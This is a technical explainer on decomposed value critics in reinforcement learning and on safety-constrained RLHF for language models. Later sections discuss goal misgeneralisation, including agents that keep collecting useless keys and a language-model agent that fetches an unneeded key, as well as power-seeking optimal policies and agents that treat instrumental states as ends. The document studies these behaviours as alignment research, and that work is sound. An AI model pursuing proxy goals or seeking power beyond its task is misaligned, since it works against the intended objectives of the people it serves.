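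Changing the weights therefore gives one step of policy improvement. If the stored values are exact, the new policy is never worse than the old one under the new weights, and here the value rises from −1.8 to −1. To improve again, the critic has to learn the new policy's values, shown in the third column. Stepping right then has a higher estimated value than exiting, and the agent finds the best plan. But an agent that exits from A never visits K, so it has to explore or learn from old data to find this plan.

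In *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Lehnert, Tellex and Littman (2017) found that reusing successor features, which include component values as a special case, could help or fail in a 10 × 10 grid. When the goal moved by one cell, keeping the old features helped a great deal. When it moved from corner to corner, the agent still averaged 34.5 steps per episode, against 99.5 for ordinary Q-learning, provided it went back to random exploration after every move. In another run, where 30% of its moves were always random, the agent learned the first goal but ran out of time on the next ones, recovering only when the goal was again similar to the first.

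### Choosing among several stored policies

The agent can do better if it has kept the component values of several policies. Barreto and colleagues call their method generalised policy improvement. For new weights w, the agent computes the total value of each action under each stored policy πᵢ and takes the action with the highest total:

π(s) = argmaxₐ maxᵢ ψᵢ(s, a)·w

Here ψᵢ(s, a) is the list of component values under πᵢ. Suppose the corridor agent had once learned to walk between A and K, perhaps because K used to hold a small reward. The last column of the table gives that policy's shock values, so the agent steps right from A, turns back in K and never gets a shock.

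This avoids HRA's double counting, because each total assumes a single policy.

Barreto and colleagues prove that if every stored action value is within ε of the truth, the new policy satisfies

Q^π(s, a) ≥ maxᵢ Q^πᵢ(s, a) − 2ε/(1 − γ)

If the value estimates are exact, an agent that always takes the action with the highest value under any stored policy does at least as well as every stored policy in every state. It could take that action once and then follow the stored policy with that value, and choosing again at each later step can only help. The agent can even beat all the stored policies if different ones are best in different states. Errors in the estimates can do more harm when the agent looks further ahead. An error ε of 0.1 allows a loss of up to 2 at a discount factor of 0.9 and up to 20 at 0.99.

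The guarantee is relative to the policies in the agent's library, not to the best possible policy. Suppose the fork has a third path with 7 of food and 7 of water, and the agent has learned one policy for food alone and one for water alone. The new weights are one half for each. At the fork, the agent correctly takes the third path, which is worth 7. One step earlier, moving to the fork is worth only 4.5 under either stored policy, so the agent would accept coins worth 5 instead, even though going to the fork and taking the third path is worth 6.3.

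A second theorem gives an upper bound on this loss based on the distance between the new weights and the nearest weights the agent has trained on. The bound can be very loose. In this example it is about 141, while the actual loss is 1.3. *State2vec* (2019) describes the same weakness, that little carries over when all the earlier tasks differ greatly from the new one.

Barreto and colleagues tested the method on 250 navigation tasks in a row, each with new random rewards for three kinds of object. Its average return was more than double that of another method that reuses old policies, and that method's return was roughly double Q-learning's. A simulated arm trained to reach 4 targets also improved at reaching 8 others. *Full-Gradient Successor Feature Learning for Multi-Task Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses the same rule to choose among stored policies.

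The library adds more computation than Byrnes's few percent. With ten policies and 20 components, the agent needs 200 value estimates per action and must learn most of them off-policy. Barreto and colleagues suggest saving a new policy only when its weights are far enough from those already stored.

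## Separate reward and cost critics in language-model fine-tuning

In the corridor example, an engineer chooses how much weight to give shocks. Developers of language models face a similar choice because they want answers that are both helpful and harmless, and a detailed answer to a dangerous question is helpful but not harmless. Some training methods keep a separate critic for each goal and set the weight on harm automatically during training.

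### Tokens as actions

Fine-tuning from human feedback treats writing as reinforcement learning. The state is the prompt plus the answer so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the policy is the language model. The reward comes from another network, the reward model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. It gives each finished answer a score R and trains so that

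P(people prefer answer 1 to answer 2) = σ(R₁ − R₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A lead of one point therefore means that people prefer the first answer 73% of the time.

The reward model gives its score only at the last token. Each token also has a penalty for drifting from the starting model, equal to β times the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one. If β is 0.1 and training has raised a token's probability from 0.25 to 0.5, the penalty is 0.1 × ln 2 ≈ 0.07. The critic takes a prefix (the prompt and a partial answer) and predicts the final score minus the remaining penalties.

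### Two labels, two models and two critics

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) splits this process in two, starting with the labels. Crowdworkers marked an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence or privacy violation. They then ranked pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If a user asks for help with a crime, a detailed answer can rank higher for helpfulness and a refusal higher for harmlessness. The workers agreed with one another 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave one overall preference.

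The helpfulness rankings train the reward model, and the harm rankings train a cost model that gives more harmful answers higher scores. Rankings alone can't determine which score separates safe answers from unsafe ones, because adding 5 to every score would leave all the differences unchanged. Dai and colleagues therefore also trained the cost model on the safe and unsafe labels, which pushes the scores of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it.

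During fine-tuning, PPO estimates one advantage from the reward, A_r, and one from the cost, A_c, with a critic for each. Before PPO's usual clipping, which limits the size of each update, the actor's training signal for a token is

(A_r − λA_c) / (1 + λ)

where λ is the weight on harm. Suppose a token makes the answer more helpful than the critic expected, with A_r = 0.6, but also more harmful, with A_c = 0.5.

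| λ | Training signal | Effect on the token |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (0.6 − 0.25) / 1.5 = +0.23 | more likely |
| 1.2 | (0.6 − 0.6) / 2.2 = 0 | no change |
| 2 | (0.6 − 1) / 3 = −0.13 | less likely |

Dividing by 1 + λ keeps the signal from growing as λ rises. It also explains an odd detail of the method, which subtracts half of the drift penalty from the reward and adds the other half to the cost. If D is the drift penalty, the combined reward is

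[(R − D/2) − λ(C + D/2)] / (1 + λ) = (R − λC) / (1 + λ) − D/2

so the weight on drift stays the same whatever λ is. A side effect is that the cost critic predicts some drift as well as harm. With β = 0.1, an expected total log ratio of 20 over the rest of an answer adds 1 to its estimate.

### A weight that training adjusts

The goal is to maximise the average reward while keeping the average cost at or below a limit. If J is the average cost minus the limit, λ changes by

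ln λ ← ln λ + αλJ

In the second and third rounds of training, the limit was −3, well inside the safe range. If λ is 1, the step size α is 0.04 and the average cost is −1, then J = 2 and λ rises to 1.08. Once the average cost falls below −3, λ shrinks and helpfulness counts for more again.

Separate critics work well when the cost weight λ changes, for the reason Byrnes gave. A single critic trained on R − λC would have to relearn its estimates every time λ changed, while separate reward and cost critics can keep their estimates until the language model itself changes.

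Dai and colleagues ran three rounds of fine-tuning on Alpaca-7B, a small model by 2023 standards. Its share of harmful answers on their test prompts fell from 53% to 2.5%. In human comparisons, its Elo rating, a score based on wins and losses, rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness, which corresponds to beating the starting model about 89% and 80% of the time. They also tried seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100, and none matched the adaptive λ on both helpfulness and harmlessness. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the second critic, so the gains may come from the separate labels and the adaptive weight.

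### Six networks instead of four

PPO with a single reward keeps four networks in memory: the policy, the frozen starting model, the reward model and the critic. Adding a cost model and a cost critic makes six. The table estimates the memory for networks of 7 billion parameters each, assuming 2 bytes per parameter for a frozen network and 16 for one in training, a common figure that includes gradients and optimiser state. The estimates exclude the memory used to process text.

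| Setup | In training | Frozen | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward | policy, critic | starting model, reward model | 252 GB |
| Reward and cost, separate critics | policy, two critics | starting model, reward model, cost model | 378 GB |
| Reward and cost, critics with a shared trunk | policy, one critic with two heads | starting model, reward model, cost model | 266 GB |
| Reward and cost, no critics | policy | starting model, reward model, cost model | 154 GB |

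The full split uses 50% more memory. If the critics share a trunk (all the layers below their outputs), the second critic adds only one output, with about 4,000 weights in a model of this size. This saves 112 of the additional 126 GB, and most of the remaining 14 GB is the frozen cost model. However, training one output can then disturb the other, as happened with food and shock in the earlier example of shared layers.

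### When λ overshoots

The corridor example shows how an adaptive weight can be unstable. If the shock counts as a cost of 2 and the agent in K can either go on or turn back once before walking to the food, going on yields 9 in food at a cost of 2, and turning back yields 7.29 at a cost of 1.62. With a limit of 1.8 on average cost, an agent that goes on exceeds the limit, so λ rises. Once λ passes 4.5, the agent turns back, which brings its cost below the limit, so λ falls until the agent goes on again. The limit may hold on average over training, while at any one moment the agent either exceeds it or is too cautious. The best policy within the limit goes on 47% of the time, with an average cost of exactly 1.8 and an average yield of 8.1 in food.

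Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025) met this instability in *Safe RLHF-V*, which extends the method to models that take images as well as text. Plain updates of λ could make the model collapse, so they capped λ. In their training curves, λ quickly reached the cap and stayed there, then oscillated along with the reward and cost, and finally fell to zero as harmful answers became rare. Results with fixed weights were again sensitive to the value chosen, and extreme values produced gibberish.

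GPT-4o judged the fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-7B better than its starting model 69% of the time on safety and 72% on helpfulness. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the figures were 58% and 77%. PPO trained on safety alone reached 96% on safety with LLaVA, so the balanced method gave up a lot of safety on that model.

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, replace the moving λ with a fixed penalty that applies only above the limit:

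maximise J_R − λ max(J, 0)

Here J_R is the average reward. In the corridor, an agent that always goes on has J_R = 9 and exceeds the limit by 0.2. At λ = 4 it scores 9 − 4 × 0.2 = 8.2, which is higher than the 8.1 of the best policy within the limit. At λ = 5 it scores only 8. Any fixed weight above 4.5 therefore gives the best policy within the limit the higher score, and the objective itself does not have to oscillate.

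Nobody knows the right threshold for a language model in advance, but Pandit and colleagues give a bound. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, a policy can gain at most R_max by breaking the limit, so a penalty of R_max/ε keeps the excess to at most ε. If rewards can be as low as −R_max, the possible gain and the required penalty both double. The bound applies to the best possible policy, which training may not find. In practice, the researchers choose a moderate λ by experiment, without reference to R_max. Their limit still applies to the average answer, so many safe answers can offset a very harmful one.

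Human judges compared the new model with Safe RLHF's on 1,172 prompts, including attempts to trick the models into harmful answers. Counting ties as half a win, the new model won 54% of comparisons on helpfulness and 59% on harmlessness. The two models were also trained with different cost models, so the improvement can't be attributed to the fixed penalty alone.

### A safety test before release

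A model's average cost on a sample of prompts may be below the limit only by chance. To guard against this, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a margin to the average cost during training, based on how much the costs vary. They then test the finished model on held-out prompts and release it only if an upper confidence bound on its average cost is below the limit.

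Suppose the limit is 0, the average cost on the test prompts is −0.5, the standard deviation is 4, and the researchers accept a 10% risk of approving an unsafe model. With 400 test prompts, the bound is −0.5 + 1.28 × 4/√400 = −0.24, and the model passes. With 100 prompts, it is −0.5 + 1.29 × 4/√100 = +0.02, and the method returns no model.

In 30 trials with a model of 1.5 billion parameters, every candidate passed and none was unsafe by the cost model's standard. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 trials without a failure would happen about 4% of the time. GPT-4 also compared answers from a larger model trained with the new method to Safe RLHF's answers on 100 prompts. It rated the new method's answers more helpful on 55 prompts and less helpful on 30, and more harmless on 46 and less harmless on 29.

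The guarantee applies to the cost model's average score, and it assumes that users send the same kinds of prompts as those in the test. The researchers also trained the cost model using only the harm rankings, without the safe and unsafe labels that Dai and colleagues had added. Rankings don't determine which score separates safe answers from unsafe ones, so a guarantee that the average score is below 0 need not mean that the average answer is safe.

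### Versions without critics

The method with the safety test has separate reward and cost models but no critics. It samples two answers to each prompt and uses the score of one as the baseline for the other. This saves memory, as the last row of the table shows. But every token in an answer gets the same signal, and no part of the system estimates, partway through an answer, how much harm is still to come.

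Direct preference optimisation (DPO) also drops reinforcement learning. It trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, making preferred answers more likely relative to the starting model. Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, developed an early version with a safety constraint because they found that constrained reinforcement learning took a lot of computation and was often unstable. SafeDPO, as *BSO* (2026) describes it, changes the data instead. When people preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, it swaps the two, then trains with an extra margin for such pairs.

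Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, train two language models in sequence. The first, π_R, learns only from helpfulness preferences. The second, π, learns from harm preferences and gets its information about helpfulness from π_R. Du et al. count two trained models for their method and three for Safe RLHF (the reward model, the cost model and the final language model), leaving out critics.

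Anyone who keeps both models can still recover a cost for each finished answer. If each model is the exact optimum for its objective, their equations imply

C(answer) = (β/λ) ln[π_R(answer) / π(answer)] + a constant for the prompt

Suppose β = 0.1, λ = 0.5, and the first model is 100 times as likely as the second to write a certain answer. That answer's cost is then 0.92 higher than the cost of an answer that both models are equally likely to write. If the developers release only the second model, the breakdown into reward and cost is lost.

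Developers can also set the trade-off between reward and cost when the model is in use. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) leave the language model unchanged, have it write several answers, and return the one with the highest R − λC. If one answer has a reward of 3 and a cost of 1, and another has a reward of 2 and a cost of −1, the method picks the second when λ exceeds 0.5. Developers can estimate λ from a small set of prompts and recompute it for a stricter cost limit without retraining the model. In the paper's tests, the best version came close to the fine-tuned models, but it has to write every answer in full before choosing one. The method can also apply the score token by token, but the calibrated λ is then only a heuristic, because an exact rule would have to account for every possible continuation, which is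 similar to what a critic estimates from a partial answer.

### Normalising each reward separately

In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used method without a critic, the model writes a group of answers to each prompt. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. With several rewards, developers usually add them up first. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses an example with two answers and two rewards, each 0 or 1, to show what this loses.

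| Total rewards of the two answers | GRPO advantages | GDPO advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −1.41 and 1.41 |

GRPO treats an answer that earns both rewards like one that earns a single reward. GDPO normalises each reward within the group before adding them, then rescales the sums across the whole batch of prompts. Normalising the rewards separately also keeps a high-variance reward from dominating the others. *Decomposer* (2026) describes this problem in work on turning music into programs. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses GDPO to train a search agent.

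Some differences still cancel. If three answers earn 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other, every total is 1 and GRPO's advantages are all zero. GDPO's separate advantages are nonzero, but with equal weights they are exact opposites and also sum to zero, although the GDPO paper gives this as a case where its method keeps a difference. Normalising also changes the trade-offs between rewards, as it did with the ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man. A group of answers with tiny differences in harm would get harm advantages as large as those of a group with huge differences.

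Liu, Dong and colleagues tested GDPO on correctness, format, length and bugs, not on harm. When a model of 1.5 billion parameters learned to call software tools, average accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO. In mathematics, the researchers rewarded correct answers and answers of at most 4,000 tokens. On problems from AIME, a difficult contest, a model of the same size got these results:

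| AIME results | Correct | Over the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 29.8% | 91.5% |
| GRPO | 23.1% | 10.8% |
| GDPO | 29.4% | 6.5% |

GDPO made the answers much shorter with almost no loss of accuracy, though GRPO was slightly more accurate in several of the mathematics comparisons with larger models.

Halving the weight on the length reward barely changed how often a 7-billion-parameter model exceeded the length limit, because short answers are much easier to learn than correct ones. Giving the length reward only for correct answers, a non-linear rule, worked better. This change raised the model's AIME accuracy after GDPO training from 53.1% to 57.7%, compared with 55.4% before training, but it also increased the share of answers over the limit from 0.2% to 12.3%.

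### What the cost critic records

A cost critic learns which prefixes lead to answers that the cost model scores as harmful. Suppose harmful instructions score +5 and refusals −5, and ignore the drift penalty. If the model gives the instructions 90% of the time after "Sure, here are the steps", that prefix has a cost value of 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 5 = 4. If it gives them only 5% of the time after "I can't help with that", that prefix has a cost value of −4.5. A developer who follows the estimate through an answer can see where a harmful ending becomes likely, which a single score for the whole answer doesn't show.

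Like any value, this estimate depends on the policy. If training teaches the model to break off and refuse 80% of the time after "Sure, here are the steps", the value of that prefix falls from 4 to −3. The estimate also can't be used to tell why the model behaves as it does. The value is 4 whether the model writes the instructions because the user asked for them or because similar text was common in its training data. Splitting the value by where the reward arrives, as a successor representation does, wouldn't help much, since the whole score arrives on the last token.

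The critic also learns the cost model's mistakes. If the cost model wrongly gives −5 to a harmful but politely worded answer, an accurate critic predicts −5. Harm seems to be harder to learn than helpfulness. With 5,000 training comparisons, Ji and colleagues' reward model ranked 82% of test pairs correctly, but their cost model ranked only 55% correctly, barely better than guessing. With 30,000 comparisons, the figures were 86% and 80%.

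Cost models can make equally large mistakes in the other direction, by marking safe answers as unsafe. Pandit and colleagues had Safe RLHF's language model answer 1,000 prompts, then asked people to check every answer that at least one of two cost models had marked as safe. Their own cost model marked 786 answers as safe, and people agreed on 714 of them. Safe RLHF's cost model marked only 94 as safe. It had classified 85% to 96% of answers correctly in its developers' tests, so the new prompts may have differed greatly from its training data. Pandit and colleagues attribute its errors to sensitivity to alarming words. One answer it marked as unsafe was a refusal that called social engineering "dangerous and unethical" and told the user not to attempt it. A critic trained on such scores would learn to predict high costs as soon as the language model began to warn the user.

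## Why component values cannot identify instrumental subgoals

A critic that separates food from shock shows which kinds of reward lie ahead, but not which states the agent must pass through to get them. In the corridor, K is an instrumental subgoal in the version where it holds the key to the door, but not in the bare version. The component values are the same in both versions, and more training would not make them differ.

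### The argument

1. A component value depends only on the future rewards of that component under the stated policy.
2. An instrumental state has no reward of its own. It is worth reaching only because it makes later rewards obtainable.
3. Whether it does so depends on what would happen if the agent skipped it, and the policy never skips it.
4. Two states can therefore share every component value although only one of them is a subgoal.

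In the corridor example, K has a food value of 9 and a shock value of −2 with or without a key in it, because the agent picks up the key whenever the door requires one. The values for A (8.1 and −1.8) and D (10 and 0) are also the same in both versions. A program that reads all six numbers therefore receives the same input in both versions and must give the same verdict on K, which will be wrong in one of them.

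Splitting the value further doesn't distinguish the two versions. Their rewards match at every step, so splitting by time gives the same result in both, as does a distributional critic. The successor representation also has the same entries, and adding food to K would raise A's food value by the same amount in both.

The argument does not rule out identifying the subgoal from the values of states the agent normally avoids. In the key version, the state has to include whether the agent is carrying the key, because the door's behaviour depends on it. A complete table would therefore have an entry for standing in K without the key, with a food value of 0.

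### Taking the key away

Suppose someone removes the key before the agent sets out. In the key version, the agent walks to K, finds nothing and can't get past the door. In the bare version, it walks on as before. To make the comparison fair, we can add a key that fits no lock to the bare version and remove that too.

| | Food and shock values of A with the key | Without the key |
|---|---|---|
| The door requires the key | 8.1, −1.8 | 0, 0 |
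| The door is always open | 8.1, −1.8 | 8.1, −1.8 |

This does identify the subgoal, and the components add detail. An ordinary critic would show only that the key is worth 6.3, while the components show that the key gives access to food worth 8.1 and exposes the agent to a shock worth −1.8.

But someone has to think of removing the key, because nothing in the critic singles it out from other objects. A room with 20 objects allows 20 single removals and more than a million combinations, and testing only single removals can miss what matters. If a spare key lies in A, removing either key leaves the food value at 8.1, and the value drops to 0 only when both are removed.

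The critic also needs accurate values for the situation without the key. An agent that always picks up the key never experiences the shut door, so a neural network might give K without the key the same food value of 9 that it learned for K with the key. The comparison would then show no difference. Running the agent in a simulator without the key would avoid this problem.

How much value the key adds also depends on whether the agent may change its plan. If a detour around the door takes five extra steps, an agent that keeps stepping right still gets nothing without the key. An agent that replans gets a food value of 8.1 × 0.9⁵ = 4.78, so the key adds only 8.1 − 4.78 = 3.32.

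Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, test for subgoals by guaranteeing the outcome instead of removing it. By their basic definition, an agent intends an outcome of its action if another action would be just as good were it guaranteed to cause the same outcome. For example, a robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, because it would skip fetching them if they were sure to arrive anyway.

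To apply this to the corridor, we add a bypass from A to the door that avoids K and takes as long as the route through K. In the key version, going through K is worth 6.3 and the bypass is worth 0. If the agent were sure to have the key either way, the bypass would also be worth 6.3, so the agent goes through K to get the key. In the bare version, the bypass is already worth 6.3.

The definition also excludes side effects. Ward and colleagues give the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would still start the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so he didn't intend to destroy it.

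To apply the formal definition, someone must build a causal model with named variables such as "has the key". Ward and colleagues also give a version based only on behaviour, but it matches the model-based one only for an agent that adapts optimally to every relevant change. An agent that collects useless keys doesn't adapt optimally.

### A reward for the key

A designer could instead add a pseudo-reward, an artificial reward for reaching a subgoal, and give it a separate head. If each entry into K earned a pseudo-reward of 2, the key head would output a value of 2 in A. This value tracks the agent's approach to K, but it would be the same if the key were useless.

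Adding this head to the total would also change what the agent pursues. If the agent can turn back in K, walking from A to the food is worth 2 + 6.3 = 8.3, while walking back and forth between A and K is worth 2/(1 − 0.81) = 10.5, so the agent never goes for the food. In this corridor, any pseudo-reward above about 1.48 has that effect. Giving the pseudo-reward only once per key would prevent the loop, but the agent would still detour for keys that open nothing.

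Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how severe this can become. In their example, an agent spends a long time in a common state with no reward before it reaches an instrumental state, where it receives a reward of −1. From there it can move to a goal state, which gives a large reward and returns it to the common state.

Suppose the goal is worth 100 and each attempt to leave the common state succeeds 1% of the time. A full round takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or 0.97 per step. If the reward function mistakenly gives the instrumental state +5, staying there earns 5 per step, while full rounds earn only 1.03. The agent stays, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible result. Marklund and colleagues prove this sensitivity only for their three-state example. They expect similar failures wherever the agent can't often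 revisit the rewarding states but can easily remain in an instrumental one.

Their work also shows how the second premise can fail in practice. Reward models often learn from people's choices, and people choose partly based on what they expect to happen later. If people compared single steps in the corridor this way, a standard reward model would learn rewards of 6.3 for A, 7 for K and 10 for D, give or take a constant. K would then have its own reward, and a component critic trained on these rewards would represent the subgoal as a final goal.

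The designer can avoid changing the agent's goals by leaving the key head out of the sum. The head is then a general value function that predicts visits to K, but it still doesn't show whether the agent needs the key.

### Splitting value by subtask

A method called MAXQ uses pseudo-rewards without letting them distort the main value. Dietterich (1999), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, has the programmer divide a task into subtasks, each with its own stopping rule. The value of choosing a within subtask i is

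Q(i, s, a) = V(a, s) + C(i, s, a)

where a is an action or a smaller subtask. V(a, s) is the expected reward while a runs, and the completion function C is the expected reward for finishing i afterwards.

Dietterich's example is a taxi that must fetch a passenger and deliver them. Each action costs 1 and a delivery earns 20, without discounting. In one state, the taxi is one square from the passenger, and the trip to the destination takes seven moves. The total value of 10 splits as follows:

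| Part of the task | Value |
|---|---|
| Move one square | −1 |
| Finish driving to the passenger | 0 |
| Finish fetching by picking the passenger up | −1 |
| Finish the whole task by delivering the passenger | 12 |

This split shows that the taxi is fetching the passenger and that the positive reward comes only afterwards. In the corridor, a "get the key" subtask would split A's value into 0 for getting the key and 0.9 × 7 = 6.3 for the rest. But a "visit K" subtask in the bare version of the corridor would produce the same split. MAXQ shows a subgoal because the programmer put it in the hierarchy, whether or not the agent needs to reach it.

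MAXQ learns two completion functions for each subtask to keep pseudo-rewards from "contaminating" the values, as Dietterich puts it. The agent uses one, which includes the pseudo-reward, to choose actions inside the subtask. The other counts only real reward, and its values are used in the larger task. The agent can therefore head for the key during the "get the key" subtask without adding the key's pseudo-reward to the value of the whole task.

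The hierarchy has other drawbacks. The full taxi representation needs 14,000 entries, compared with 3,000 for ordinary Q-learning, although ignoring irrelevant details within subtasks can reduce this. The passenger's destination, for instance, doesn't matter until the taxi has picked the passenger up. The agent also optimises each subtask separately, so a robot may leave a room by the nearest door even when another door leads to the goal sooner. Dietterich found that subtasks were easy to define wrongly, and that the agent sometimes looped forever as a result.

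### Chaining goal values

A universal value function approximator (UVFA) can treat K as a goal without a programmer's hierarchy. To test whether K lies on a best path from A to F, we can chain two goal values:

V(A, K) × γ × V(K, F) = 1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 = V(A, F)

The extra γ is needed because a goal one step away has a value of 1, so the two values together discount one step too few. If going through K took longer than the best path, the product would be below 0.81.

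K passes in both versions, and so does D, as in the similar check on the successor representation. Being on a best path is therefore not enough to make a state a subgoal. Checking for alternatives helps only partly. If the bare corridor had a bypass one step longer than the route through K, K would still be on the only best path, but the agent would lose little value without K because the bypass would give a goal value of 0.73.

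Chaining also requires the right description of the goal. If the critic represents K only as a position, it can't distinguish arriving with the key from arriving without it. An algorithm that searches for the state with the highest product also tends to select states with overestimated values. Kang, Kim and Oh found that ordinary networks overvalue positions just across a wall from the goal, so such a position could look like an excellent subgoal.

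### Averaging over many goals

Some states are useful for many purposes, and it is possible to measure this without naming a subgoal. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define a state's POWER as

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s) − R(s)]

The average is over a chosen distribution of reward functions, V\*(s) is the highest value achievable from s under each one, and R(s) is the reward for being in s now. The definition subtracts R(s) because the agent can't change where it already is. The factor in front puts the result on the scale of a single reward.

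If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a state the agent can never leave has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one random draw. If the agent can choose one of two states and stay in it, the POWER is 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

Suppose the corridor agent can move both ways and stop in any cell, and γ is close to 1. With the key it can choose among four cells, for a POWER of 4/5. Without the key it can choose between A and K, for a POWER of 2/3. The key therefore increases the agent's options, but as before, finding this out requires comparing the cases with and without the key. The POWER at K, once the agent has picked up any key there, is 4/5 in both versions.

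POWER also measures usefulness in general rather than usefulness for the agent's actual goal. A key to two empty storerooms would raise it as much as the key to D and F. POWER depends on the chosen distribution of rewards, and Turner and colleagues point out that a distribution that rewards only a dead end gives the dead end the highest POWER. Computing the average also requires the optimal value for every reward function in the distribution. A UVFA could estimate many of these values, but its errors would affect the average.

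POWER is more useful when nobody knows an agent's reward. Turner and colleagues prove that, in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. A state with high POWER is therefore a reasonable guess for what such an agent might seek.

### Agents that collected too many keys

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent in mazes containing keys and chests, where it could learn to pursue a subgoal, collecting keys, even when extra keys were no longer useful. Opening a chest used up one key and was the only way to earn a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so the agent could use every key, while the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests.

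The trained agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Occasionally it was distracted by the pictures of keys in its on-screen inventory and spent the rest of the episode trying to reach them. Langosco and colleagues describe its learned objective as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest this objective was easier to learn because keys offer more frequent feedback than chests. Other objectives could explain the same behaviour.

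*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the effect in a similar maze game. Most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, and the test levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. With standard training, the agents kept putting keys first at test time until about 10% of the training levels had surplus keys, as the test levels did.

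Another method trained the agent on levels where it fell furthest short of the best possible score. When the best scores were computed exactly, this worked even if levels with surplus keys were very rare. When the best scores were estimated from past attempts, one version did worse than standard training. Agents seldom did well by chance on levels with few chests, so the method probably underestimated how much better they could do on those levels.

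### What a split critic would have shown

Splitting the reward by component would have added nothing in this task. Chests were the only source of reward, so the single component's value would have equaled the ordinary value.

An accurate critic's values wouldn't have shown much sign of the problem either. Langosco and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.999, so a 20-step detour for a useless key lowers the value of opening a chest by only 2%, provided that time doesn't run out. An inaccurate critic could have been misleading, because extra keys usually led to extra chests in training, and it might have learned to expect another chest from every key. The label "chests" would then correctly identify the reward being predicted, but the prediction would be wrong in the test.

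A separate head that predicted how many keys the agent would collect could have shown a developer the surplus, for example by predicting five more keys when only two chests were left. But before training, the developer would have had to choose key collection as a signal to predict.

The critic's values might also differ from what drives the actor. Langosco and colleagues tested this in CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin was always next to the wall at the end of the level during training. The critic's values were highest near that wall, whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made the wall passable, the actor ran through it all 114 times it got there, moving away from the position its critic valued most. The researchers didn't repeat this test with keys and chests.

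### Valued for its result or pursued regardless

An agent may collect a key because it expects the key to lead to food, or it may keep collecting keys after they stop leading to food. To distinguish these cases in the corridor, we can move the key to an alcove beside K, one step in and one step back, and leave the door open so that the key is useless. Going on from K is then worth 9 of food and −2 of shock, while fetching the key first is worth 7.29 and −1.62.

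| Agent in K | Estimated total for going on | Estimated total for fetching the key | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate critic chooses the action | 7 | 5.67 | go on |
| Critic still treats the door as locked | 0 | 5.67 | fetch the key |
| Separate actor has learned a habit | 7 | 5.67 | fetch the key |
| Key earns a pseudo-reward of 2 | 7 | 7.67 | fetch the key |

Three of these agents fetch the useless key, and the component values help to explain why. The agent with the outdated critic has a food estimate of 0 for going on, which is wrong, so it still values the key for what it leads to. It should stop fetching the key once the critic learns that the door is open. The agent with the habitual actor has a critic that already gives going on a higher value, so correcting the critic wouldn't help. The agent with the pseudo-reward chooses the key because of the key head's estimate, and it will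 keep fetching keys for as long as they earn that reward.

Another test is to set the food weight to zero, as Byrnes's proposal allows. The agent with the outdated critic would stop fetching the key, because its value for fetching the key would then include only the expected shock. The habitual actor, which doesn't consult the critic, would keep fetching it, and so would the agent with the pseudo-reward.

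*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the open-door test on a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, which received each grid as text. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. With the door removed, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs. It made few mistakes overall, but 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. In another grid, which had two equally short paths and a useless key on one of them, the model picked up the key 67% of the time.

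The model therefore usually stopped pursuing the key when the key had no use, but not always. These tests can't show which kind of agent in the table the model resembles, because they recorded its moves but no value estimates to compare them with.
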